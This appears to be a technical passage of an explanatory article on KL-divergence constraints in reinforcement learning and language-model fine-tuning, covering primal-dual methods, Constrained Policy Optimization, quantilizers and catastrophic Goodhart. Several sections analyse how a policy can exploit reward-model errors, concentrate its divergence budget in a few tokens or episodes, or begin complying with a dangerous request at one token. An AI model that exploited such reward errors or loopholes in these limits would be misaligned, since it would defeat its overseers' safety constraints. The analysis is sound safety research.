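For B = 3, the dual function D(λ) is 4.59 at λ = 1 and 3.97 at λ = 0.5. Its minimum, at λ = 0.566, is 3.94, which equals the best feasible return.

With the log-ratio cost and λ above zero, each multiplier has a single best policy, so someone who knew λ* could fix it and recover the constrained solution, provided that training could reach any policy. This doesn't hold for a fixed cost. Suppose instead that the second action had a fixed cost of 1 and the total cost could be at most 3. The best policy within that limit would take the second action 30% of the time, but no penalty weight would make it the only optimum. Any weight below 1 favours always taking the second action, any weight above 1 favours never taking it, and at exactly 1 every policy ties. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient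 Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn against the "scalarization fallacy", the mistake of treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with the multiplier fixed, even at its optimal value.

The exponential also magnifies errors in Q. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy for the true Q and the policy for an estimate that is off by at most ε diverge by at most 2ε/λ. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.4 nats, about as much as the example's policy diverges from π_b at each step.

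### Prior and evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as an update of beliefs. The behaviour model is the prior, exp(reward/λ) is the evidence, and the reweighted policy is the posterior. In the one-state example, the prior odds on the second action are 1 to 9. The evidence multiplies them by e², or 7.39, which gives posterior odds of 0.82 to 1 and a probability of 0.451. Training with a fixed λ is then variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to a posterior by reducing the KL divergence between them.

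Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in language-model training. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. They argue this is a flaw in the objective, not merely a result of poor exploration or a bad reward, because a language model should produce a range of text.

The Bayesian reading is less natural under a constraint. Halving λ squares the evidence factor, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. A Bayesian would set the strength of the evidence by how reliable the reward is, but a constrained algorithm sets it so that the expected cost reaches the limit. A worthless reward can therefore move the policy as far from π_b as an excellent one.

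The reading also depends on deterministic transitions, which text generation has. In a random environment, a posterior over whole trajectories would raise the probability of lucky transitions as well as good actions, but a policy only chooses actions and can't change the transition probabilities.

### Adjusting the multiplier

Nobody knows λ* in advance, so algorithms learn it. The slope of D(λ) is B − C(π_λ), and a step downhill is

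λ ← max( 0, λ + η (C(π) − B) ),

where η is a step size. This moves the cost in the right direction because D is convex, so the cost of the best policy never increases as λ rises.

At λ = 0.5 the example's total cost is 4.08, which is above a limit of 3, so λ increases. With η = 0.05, λ goes from 0.5 to 0.554, 0.562 and 0.565, and the cost falls from 4.08 to 3.17 and then 3.05. This scheme, in which the policy fully adapts to each new λ before the next update, is called dual descent. Paternain and colleagues prove that with fixed, bounded costs it comes close to the optimum even if a learning algorithm only approximately optimises the policy for each λ. In practice, running reinforcement learning to convergence for every λ takes too much computation, so most algorithms update the policy and λ together. These are called primal-dual methods. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* uses one, and some language-model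 training code adapts its penalty coefficient by a similar rule.

Dong and colleagues use the same update to keep robot policies near a pretrained one. They apply it to a moving average of the measured divergence, and they limit the divergence per action instead of its discounted total. Their policies generate an action by gradually transforming random noise. On a simulated manipulation task, the success rates of two methods with a fixed penalty weight fell from over 80% to almost zero, while the adaptive method stayed stable.

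How the multiplier λ enters training also mattered. When Dong and colleagues added the divergence to the loss as a separate penalty, the measured divergence rose well above a limit of 0.1, even though λ was adaptive. Building λ into the process that generates actions kept the divergence close to the limit. A correct dual update does not enforce a limit if the policy update responds too weakly to λ.

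### The extra term in the gradient

To train a network with parameters θ, an algorithm needs the gradient of C(π) with respect to θ. The gradient has two parts. One is the usual policy gradient, which treats the current log-ratios as fixed numbers and accounts for how θ changes the actions taken and the states that follow. The other comes from the log π inside the cost:

E[ Σ γ^t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ].

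In any state, the average of ∇ log π(a|s) under the policy is Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s). The action probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The extra gradient term from the cost's dependence on the policy is therefore zero on average, so an algorithm can record the log-ratios when it samples the actions and use them like any other cost.

Ying and colleagues point out that the slope of a general convex constraint depends on the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate. For the log-ratio cost, the slope of (1−γ)C with respect to μ(s, a) is log π(a|s) − log π_b(a|s), which requires only two probabilities.

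The extra term averages to zero only when the actions come from the policy that the algorithm is differentiating. If the algorithm makes several updates from one batch, the first update changes the policy, and the term no longer averages to zero in later updates. Including the term also adds noise in any finite sample.

### Networks that cannot represent every policy

Strong duality applies to a search over all policies, but a network can represent only some of them. For fixed, bounded costs, Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting duality gap is at most proportional to ε/(1−γ), where ε measures how closely the network can match any policy. They tested this in a grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. With exact optimisation, the gap nearly vanished. When they forced the policy to treat groups of squares alike, the gap grew with group size, and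 with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

Their measure of closeness sums absolute differences in probability, so policies that are close under it can still have different log-ratio costs. For example, a network might copy a policy perfectly except that it gives probability 0.001 to an action to which π_b gives 10⁻³⁰. The difference in probability is negligible, but this action alone adds about 0.06 nats to the divergence at each step where this happens.

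*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to write database queries. It avoids this problem by assuming that the network can match any policy's probabilities and its KL divergence from the reference model at the same time, each to within ν. The gap is then at most proportional to ν. The divergence is a fixed penalty in the objective, and the constraints concern other things, such as the format of the answer.

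The same assumption bounds the duality gap when the divergence is the constraint. Here each response is one action, and R is the largest absolute value the reward can take. When ν < B, we can solve the unrestricted problem with the tighter limit B − ν and choose a network that matches the solution to within ν. This network satisfies the original limit, and its return is at most Rν lower than the solution's. Tightening the limit lowers the optimal return by at most λ_ν ν, where λ_ν is the optimal multiplier for the tighter limit. The duality gap is therefore at most (R + λ_ν)ν.

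That is reassuring only if ν is small. Paternain and colleagues note that many control networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If π_b passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its reweighted version may also have two peaks. A bell curve cannot match it, and the nearest one may put much of its probability on actions that steer into the obstacle.

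### Constrained Policy Optimization

Primal-dual methods may violate the limit during training and satisfy it only at the end. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization to keep every intermediate policy close to feasible. Checking a proposed policy π′ exactly would require running it, so the algorithm predicts its return and cost from data gathered with the current policy π.

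The predictions use advantages. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the expected total cost after taking action a in state s, minus the expected total cost from s under π. The reward advantage A_r is the same thing for return. Each update solves

maximise the average of A_r(s, a), with s from d_π and a from π′,

subject to C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) × the average of A_c(s, a) ≤ B,

and an average KL(π′‖π) under d_π of at most δ.

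The average advantages are surrogates that account for the new policy's actions but use the old policy's state distribution. The last line is the trust region, which keeps π′ close enough to π for the surrogates to be accurate.

For a fixed cost function, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

B + √(2δ) γ A_max / (1−γ)²,

where A_max is the size of the largest average cost advantage of π′ in any state. The bound is loose. Their experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, for which the possible violation is about 5,600 times A_max, in tasks whose limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The case for the algorithm rests more on the experiments. In simulated robots that had to run in a circle or collect objects, it brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a primal-dual version with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected.

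The practical algorithm also uses linear approximations of the objective and the constraint and a quadratic approximation of the trust region. It solves for the multipliers from scratch at every update, then uses a line search to shrink the step until the constraints estimated from samples hold. If no step within the trust region appears feasible, the update only reduces cost, without taking reward into account.

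Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blame these approximations for poor constraint satisfaction in practice. They first compute the best new action probabilities exactly, without a network, by reweighting the old policy with an exponential of reward minus weighted cost. They then train the network to imitate the result. With the log-ratio cost, the same calculation in a single state, with Q held fixed, would give

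π′ ∝ π^(η/(η+λ)) × π_b^(λ/(η+λ)) × exp( Q/(η+λ) ),

where η is now the multiplier on the trust region. The new policy starts from a weighted geometric mean of the previous policy and the behaviour model. Without the limit on the log-ratio cost, λ is zero and π_b disappears from the formula.

### What the moving cost adds to the bound

The log-ratio of the new policy to π_b is the old log-ratio plus the log-ratio of the new policy to the old one. Averaging over the new policy's behaviour gives

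C(π′) = E[ Σ γ^t c_π(s_t, a_t) ] + (1/(1−γ)) Σ d_π′(s) KL(π′(·|s)‖π(·|s)),

where the expectation is over runs of π′ and c_π is the old cost function. Constrained Policy Optimization is built to predict the first term. The second term is never negative, so leaving it out always understates the cost. In the one-state example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6) gives 7.31 nats under the old cost function and 7.51 in truth, and the missing 0.20 is the second term.

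The trust region nearly bounds that term, but it weights states by d_π instead of d_π′. Achiam and colleagues prove a lemma that bridges the difference. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences. By the lemma, the distance between d_π and d_π′ is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average distance between the two policies, which is at most √(δ/2) inside the trust region. If K_max is the largest value of KL(π′‖π) in any state, the full bound becomes

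C(π′) ≤ B + √(2δ) γ A_max/(1−γ)² + δ/(1−γ) + γ K_max √(δ/2)/(1−γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the third term alone is 2 nats per update. The algorithm measures the cost again before the next update, so these errors don't build up unnoticed, but 2 nats is a serious overshoot if the limit is 3.

The problem is clearest when training starts at π_b, as it usually does for language models. The log-ratio is then zero for every action, so the cost advantages and the slope of the constraint are also zero. The linearised constraint therefore predicts that no update will change the cost, and the second term contains the entire cost of the first update. In the one-state example, a step from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2) raises the cost by 0.44 nats.

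One remedy is to tighten the limit by δ/(1−γ). Another is to add the missing curvature to the constraint. The algorithm already approximates KL(π′‖π) with a quadratic for the trust region, and dividing that quadratic by 1−γ gives an approximation of the missing term. The update remains a convex problem. Neither remedy accounts for the shift in the state distribution.

A different difficulty is that the log-ratio cost is unbounded. A fixed cost between 0 and 1 has a discounted total between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which caps A_max, but the log-ratio cost has no such cap. If the policy gives a probability of one half to an action to which π_b gives one in a billion, that action has a cost of about 20 nats. A_max depends on the worst state, however rarely the policy visits it.

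Large negative values are misleading too. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of one in a billion where π_b gives it one half. Under the old cost function, returning to that action appears to reduce the cost by 20 nats per step. The true reduction is much smaller, because the expected cost in a state cannot fall below zero. The difference between the two reductions is KL(π′‖π), which is huge here. Ding and colleagues face a similar problem with an entropy bonus, which also contains log π, and solve it by keeping every action's probability above a small minimum. For the log-ratio cost, both π and π_b need such a minimum.

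### Averages and last iterates

With a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.05, the multiplier in the one-state example ends up cycling through roughly 0.45, 0.91, 0.49 and 0.74, and the total cost cycles through 5.3, 0.9, 4.2 and 1.6. The average cost over the cycle is exactly the limit of 3, because the multiplier returns to where it started only if the differences between the cost and the limit add up to zero. Yet two of the four policies exceed the limit by a wide margin, and a designer could happen to stop training at either one.

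Many convergence theorems concern averages of this kind. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022), for instance, uses the linearity of return and cost in the occupancy measure to analyse average improvement over T steps. Ding and colleagues object that such averages can hide oscillation, which matters when someone has to deploy a single policy. The convexity of the log-ratio cost partly eases this problem. A policy with the cycle's average occupancy measure has a cost of 2.75 nats, which is within the limit, and earns 3.80 instead of the optimal 3.94. But finding that policy requires averaging behaviour, which averaging the weights of several networks does not generally do.

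For convex constraints, Ying and colleagues prove that the shortfall in return and the constraint violation after T iterations both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving them takes about eight times as many iterations. Using a slightly stricter constraint can eliminate the violation while the shortfall still shrinks at the same rate. The log-ratio cost gives a convex constraint, but its slope is unbounded unless probabilities are kept above a minimum.

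Ding and colleagues give two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same pace, and in both the last policy converges to the optimum. One adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and a quadratic term for the multiplier, and converges at a sublinear rate. The other, called "optimistic", makes a trial update to anticipate the next gradient before each real update. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, though the factor depends on the problem. Both results assume that the reward and cost are fixed functions of state and action with values between 0 and 1.

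Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, extend the optimistic approach to language models. They illustrate the problem with plain updates using a game in which one player changes x to raise x·y and the other changes y to lower it. When both move at once, each responds to the other's previous position, and they spiral outwards. They prove that their method's last policy converges at a linear rate when the policy can be any distribution over responses. For neural networks, it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the approximation error.

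In their two-response example, plain updates failed to converge and optimistic ones reached the optimum. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful under a limit on harmfulness, and the optimistic version did better on both measures. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the plain method, so the comparison shows little about how a well-tuned plain method would do. Optimism also would not stop the cycle in the one-state example, where the policy adapts fully to each λ and the swings come from overshooting.

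None of these last-iterate theorems covers a limit on the log-ratio cost. Li and colleagues penalise the KL divergence from a reference model with a fixed weight, and their multipliers apply to bounded rewards. The fixed penalty gives their objective constant curvature, which helps damp oscillation. When the divergence is the constraint, the curvature is proportional to λ and disappears as λ approaches zero. Training that starts at π_b is initially well inside the limit, so the dual update pushes λ towards zero just before the policy starts to move.

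Achiam and colleagues saw the consequences of a low multiplier in an experiment with an ordinary cost. Their primal-dual agent, a simulated four-legged robot, roughly satisfied its constraint until around iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

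## What a limit on expected cost implies about behaviour

Even if training works perfectly, so that the policy's expected total cost is exactly B, a behaviour model that almost never does anything harmful does not guarantee a policy that almost never does. In this section, episodes are finite and γ is 1 unless stated otherwise, so the expected total cost is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole trajectories.

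### The probability of a bad event

Take any event that an observer could check from the trajectory, such as a crash or a leaked password. Let p be its probability under π_b and q its probability under the policy. Recording only whether the event happened discards the rest of the trajectory, so by the data-processing inequality,

q log(q/p) + (1−q) log( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ≤ B.

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The table gives the largest q that satisfies the inequality.

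| Probability under π_b | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0068 | 0.059 | 0.52 |

A limit of 1 nat per episode allows an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance under the behaviour model π_b to happen in nearly one episode in ten. Making the behaviour model safer helps little. If B is the limit and p is the accident's probability under π_b, the largest probability q that the learned policy may give the accident is roughly B/log(1/p) when q is small. The logarithm grows slowly, so an accident a thousand times rarer under π_b may still happen with probability 0.059. Once B reaches log(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for one in a million, the policy may cause the accident in every episode. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event becomes at most ten times as likely requires a limit of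 about 0.000014 nats for the whole episode.

For text generation, this bound can't be improved. If the probability of every trajectory that contains the event is multiplied by q/p, and that of every other trajectory by (1−q)/(1−p), the divergence equals the left side exactly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how to turn such a reweighted distribution into a policy when transitions are deterministic. In a random environment, the event may depend partly on chance, which the policy can't change, so reaching the same q may require a larger divergence.

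With discounting, the inequality applies to a trajectory that stops at random, and the event counts only if it happens before the stop.

These figures describe what the limit permits. Optimising the proxy reward will use the allowance on accidents only if doing so increases that reward. If the proxy penalises crashes heavily, the best policy crashes less often than π_b does. But designers impose the limit because they don't fully trust the proxy, so the worst case is the relevant one for a safety argument.

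### Changes in expected reward

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies this to rewards. If the reward lies between −R and R, a policy within the limit has an expected reward within R√(2B) of the behaviour model's. The bound can be computed without knowing π_b, but it is loose for rare events. At B = 1 it allows the probability of any event to rise by 0.71, compared with the 0.095 above, and for B ≥ 2 it excludes nothing.

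Mroueh also notes that typical reward models end in a linear layer, so their output is unbounded. A weaker assumption than boundedness is that the reward under π_b is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected reward can then rise by at most σ√(2B). If the true reward satisfies the same assumption, its expected value can fall by at most the same amount.

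Both results follow from a more general one, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function f of the trajectory and any t > 0,

E_π[f] ≤ (1/t) ( B + log E_b[exp(t f)] ),

where E_π and E_b are averages under the policy and the behaviour model. To prove it, reweight π_b's trajectories by exp(t f) and normalise. The KL divergence from the policy to this new distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out gives the inequality. With f equal to 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise, the best choice of t recovers the bound on q.

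*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) takes f to be the size of the error in the reward. The average error under the policy then depends on the divergence and on the average of exp(t × error) under π_b. The second term gives a lot of weight to rare, large errors. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1,000 on one response in a million and exactly right on the rest. Its average error on the behaviour model's responses is 0.001, and a test on a few thousand samples would probably miss the error. A policy within 1 nat of the behaviour model can raise the average error to 95.

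*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the best policy at a given multiplier λ, the gain in expected reward is exactly λ[KL(π‖π_b) + KL(π_b‖π)]. In the one-state example at λ = 0.5, the two KL divergences are 0.408 and 0.294 nats. Half their sum is 0.351, which matches the rise in the probability of the rewarded action from 0.1 to 0.451.

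### Spending the budget unevenly

The limit applies to the sum of costs over steps, averaged over episodes, so the policy need not spread the cost evenly. A limit of 10 nats on a response of 1,000 tokens averages only 0.01 nats per token, but the policy can copy π_b on 999 tokens and incur all 10 nats on the other one. There, it can always choose a token to which π_b gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. If that token is the first word of "Yes, here is how" in reply to a dangerous request, the policy may be able to produce the rest of the answer by copying π_b, at no further cost.

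Some training methods deliberately let a model deviate more at some tokens than at others. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason about images and text, and reduces the weight on the KL divergence wherever the model stays uncertain over several tokens in a row. It treats these passages as the points where a line of reasoning branches, and in its tests this change alone raised average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the baseline. Deviating at a few decisive points often makes a model better, but it can also make it worse.

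The policy can also concentrate the cost in a few episodes. Suppose it behaves like π_b in 99% of episodes and does something very unusual in the other 1%. Under a limit of 1 nat, that behaviour can be so unusual that π_b would produce it about once in 10^46 episodes. For a language model, the expected cost is also an average over prompts, so a policy can match π_b on most prompts and depart from it almost without restriction on a few.

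The limit on the average does restrict how many episodes can be this extreme. Negative costs lower the average by at most 0.37 nats, so the share of episodes with a total of t nats or more is at most (B + 0.37)/t. At B = 1, at most 1.4% of episodes can reach 100 nats. A designer who wants a much smaller share has to constrain it directly. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a limit on the expected total cost cannot guarantee a target probability that the total exceeds a threshold, and it constrains that probability instead.

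Averaging the cost over tokens also makes the allowed total grow with the length of the response. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 1 nat for 100 tokens, 10 nats for 1,000 tokens and 100 nats for 10,000 tokens. At these lengths, the largest allowed probability of the one-in-a-million event is 0.095, 0.76 and 1, respectively. A model that learns to write longer answers therefore has a looser limit on the total, even though the per-token limit is unchanged.

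### Capping the ratio itself

A stricter alternative is to limit the likelihood ratio on every trajectory, so that no trajectory is more than k times as likely under the policy as under π_b. Then q ≤ kp for every event, and the expected amount of any non-negative harm is at most k times what it is under π_b, however the harm is distributed.

The policy with the highest expected proxy reward under this cap is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 workshop paper. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the behaviour model's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top 10%, weighted by their probability under π_b. This makes each of those outputs ten times as likely and rules out the rest. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times the behaviour model's, according to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's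 work.

*How Useful Is Quantilization For Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's second theorem, which is about optimality. If the designer knows only that the proxy never underestimates the true reward and that its average overestimate under π_b is small, the quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance among strategies with a given largest ratio. A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, because training with a KL penalty already keeps a policy near a safe one.

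A cap of k keeps the KL divergence at or below log k, but a limit on KL divergence does not imply any cap. The table compares the two for a proxy reward that is normally distributed under π_b with standard deviation 1. The last column shows the largest probability that each constraint allows for an event that has a one-in-a-million probability under π_b.

| Constraint or method | KL divergence, nats | Gain in proxy reward | Allowed probability |
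|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit of 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.00001 |
| Random choice from the top 4.1% | 3.20 | 2.15 | 0.000024 |
| Best of 10 samples | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.00001 |

At the same KL divergence from π_b, capping the likelihood ratio gains about a fifth less reward than the best policy under the KL limit. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 4.1% matches that policy's reward, and its bound on the probability of the rare event is still thousands of times lower than the KL limit's. The difference comes from how much each policy raises the probability of extreme scores. The best policy under the KL limit makes an output that scores six standard deviations above average about 39,000 times as likely as π_b does, compared with ten times for the 0.1-quantilizer.

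The last row describes best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from π_b and keeps the one with the highest score. Its ratio never exceeds n, because an output can win only if it appears among the n samples. Mroueh proves, under fairly mild conditions, that its divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured reward against divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task, and found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum reward for a given divergence. Three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short. However, reaching a divergence of 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples for each output used.

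The cap reduces performance much more when the best behaviour is rare under π_b. If π_b finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy with a cap of 10 finds one at most once in 100,000. A KL limit of 10 nats allows it to succeed 76% of the time. The cap restricts rare disasters in the same way as rare proofs, so a cap that rules out new accidents also rules out most new skills. A limit of 10 on the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues apply to occupancy measures, falls between the cap and the KL limit, allowing the one-in-a-million event a probability of 0.003.

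A cap must also apply to whole trajectories. Even if the policy can at most double the probability of each token, it can still make a particular sequence of 20 tokens about a million times as likely.

Carey tested quantilizers that imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy for walking was how far the robot leaned forward, and the reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than that agent on the true reward in all three tasks. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations was much better than plain imitation in the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on 380 recorded games only approximates one.

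### Catastrophic Goodhart

The Donsker–Varadhan bound requires the average of exp(t f) under π_b to be finite for some t > 0. Kwa and colleagues study rewards for which no such t exists. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Wealth and financial returns are standard examples.

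Their central theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π_b and has a finite mean, some policy has an expected proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction picks a high threshold x and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/x, for a constant c. The average rises by at least about c, because an outcome above x happens c/x of the time. The divergence is at most

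(c/x) log( 1 / Pr(U > x) ).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of x, so the whole expression goes to zero.

Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million and an average of 2,000. Raising that probability to 0.01 adds about 20 to the expected reward, at an expected cost of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.00001 instead also adds about 20, at an expected cost of 0.00015 nats.

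If the reward is light-tailed, a policy cannot gain much average reward at a small expected cost. When the reward exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the negative logarithm of that probability is x, so the expected cost of a given gain does not shrink as the threshold x rises. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 0.01 adds 10 to the average reward, at an expected cost of 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light-tailed reward, a limit on the divergence always limits the expected reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the limit does.

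The same theorem, applied to the true utility V instead of the proxy reward U, shows how a failure called catastrophic Goodhart can occur. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If V is light-tailed and the error X is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward while its tiny divergence keeps its true utility at about the behaviour model's level. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve true utility. True utility would fall far below the behaviour model's level only if the errors favoured harmful outputs in particular and the policy diverged enough to produce them often.

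The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. With a fixed limit above zero, the policy could in principle use a little of the allowed divergence on errors and the rest on real quality. Arguing informally from a toy model, they think the true utility is more likely to end up near the baseline, because once the proxy reward is large, giving up quality frees divergence for still more extreme errors. A cap on the ratio doesn't prevent this either. They prove that, for independent V and X, the expected utility of outputs above a threshold approaches the baseline as the threshold rises, if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with V. The quantilizer still limits harm, but in this case it selects mostly for error rather than utility.

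If the error X has light tails and is independent of the true utility V, expected V keeps rising as λ falls, even though the policy optimises U = V + X. The weight exp(U/λ) splits into exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ), so the policy reweights V exactly as it would without error at the same λ. However, part of the allowed expected cost is used to raise X, which does nothing for V. If V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, a limit of 1 nat lets V rise by 1 on average, compared with 1.41 for a perfect reward.

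The error's independence from the utility V matters as much as its light tails, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this independence holds in practice. In their example, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, but is present only when V is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and selecting for high scores drives the expected utility back to zero.

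They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models to see which kind of tail the rewards have, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. Samples of that size give little information about one-in-a-million outputs, so they also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would incur an expected cost of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search therefore found no way to exploit the reward model at low expected cost, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

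Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail. If the clipped reward lies between 0 and R, the best policy for a given λ also has a probability ratio to π_b of at most exp(R/λ), because the weights exp(reward/λ) never exceed that value and average at least 1 under π_b. This cap is too loose to be useful when λ is very small. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is about 22,000. Clipping can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose true reward is heavy-tailed, and which would ignore the largest gains and losses if its designers clipped them.

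### What the behaviour model never does

Under any finite B, the policy cannot take actions outside the support of π_b. This holds for the heavy-tail construction too, since it only reweights outputs that π_b already produces. If all the outputs that exploit a reward model's errors lie outside that support, a KL limit excludes them however large the errors are.

This defence is much weaker when "never" means "with a tiny probability". At B = 10, an event with a probability of 10^−100 under π_b can still have a probability of 0.044 under the policy. The limit prevents the policy from causing such an event routinely, but allows it in about one episode in 23. A softmax never gives an action zero probability, so strict exclusion requires the designer to set the probability of forbidden actions under π_b to zero. A learned behaviour model may also give too high a probability to events that should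 be rare.

### A smaller region around the wrong reward

Wang and colleagues object to relying on a KL limit at all, because training still maximises a flawed proxy, only over a smaller set of policies. They see the limit as a last resort that reduces the damage by keeping the policy closer to the behaviour model but doesn't correct the reward.

The alternative changes the reward. For every reward function within a set distance of the learned one, it measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that function. It then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. In training, this becomes a bonus for responses that score well but have low probability under the policy.

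They tested nine methods on a language model with half a billion parameters, training with one reward model and measuring true quality with a stronger one that was not used in training. Their method raised the stronger model's score by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. But they set the KL penalty to zero throughout, so the experiment doesn't compare a repaired reward with a KL limit. They also acknowledge that, with every method, performance can deteriorate once the trained model moves too far from the initial one, so a repaired reward may still need a limit.

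These models performed best at 27 to 45 nats per response. At 27 nats, the bound on bad events does not rule out any event that π_b produces more often than about once in 670 billion responses. A limit set in this range would have offered almost no worst-case protection.

A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues helps to settle what a smaller region can do. When a policy optimises U with multiplier λ, the change in the true utility V is exactly the covariance, under π_b, between V and the weight exp(U/λ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(U/λ). For a large λ the weight is close to a straight line in U. The change is then approximately

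ρ σ_V √(2B),

where ρ is the correlation between U and V under π_b and σ_V is the standard deviation of V. If ρ is positive, a small enough limit improves the true utility, even though the reward is wrong. If ρ is negative, even the smallest step makes things worse. This is why the definition of a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues requires correlation under the behaviour model.

For larger limits, the linear approximation no longer holds, and the exponential weighting increasingly favours the outputs with the highest proxy scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the true reward can grow exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. The designer can estimate ρ from ordinary samples and a modest number of careful judgements, but finding the limit at which the gains turn into losses requires judging outputs that π_b rarely produces.

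## When the behaviour model is itself a learned imitation

The earlier bounds limit how far a policy can move from π_b, but designers usually care more about keeping it close to the person or controller that π_b imitates. When π_b is a network trained on human driving, a tight bound keeps the policy close to the drivers only if the network accurately estimates how likely they are to take the actions the policy takes.

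### How imitation errors enter the cost

Let π_true(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator, whose behaviour is in the data, takes action a in state s. For any action,

log( π/π_true ) = log( π/π_b ) + log( π_b/π_true ).

The left side is the cost designers would like to charge. The first term on the right is the cost they can compute, and the second is the imitation error, which is positive wherever π_b overestimates the demonstrator's probability. Averaging over the policy's actions gives

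KL(π‖π_true) = KL(π‖π_b) + E_π[ log( π_b/π_true ) ].

Imitation learning does not control the last term. It usually maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, which amounts to minimising KL(π_true‖π_b), an average over the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrator's states. Suppose the demonstrator takes some action once in a billion times and π_b takes it once in 10,000. This error adds about 0.0001 nats to KL(π_true‖π_b), because it removes so little probability from other actions. But a policy that always takes this action has a computed cost of 9.2 nats when its true cost is 20.7.

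More data of the same kind improves the learned model's estimates for rare actions only slowly. A log of 10,000 decisions will probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million action, so it can't be used to tell whether that action's probability is one in a million or one in a billion. In states that the log doesn't cover, all of the model's predictions are extrapolations.

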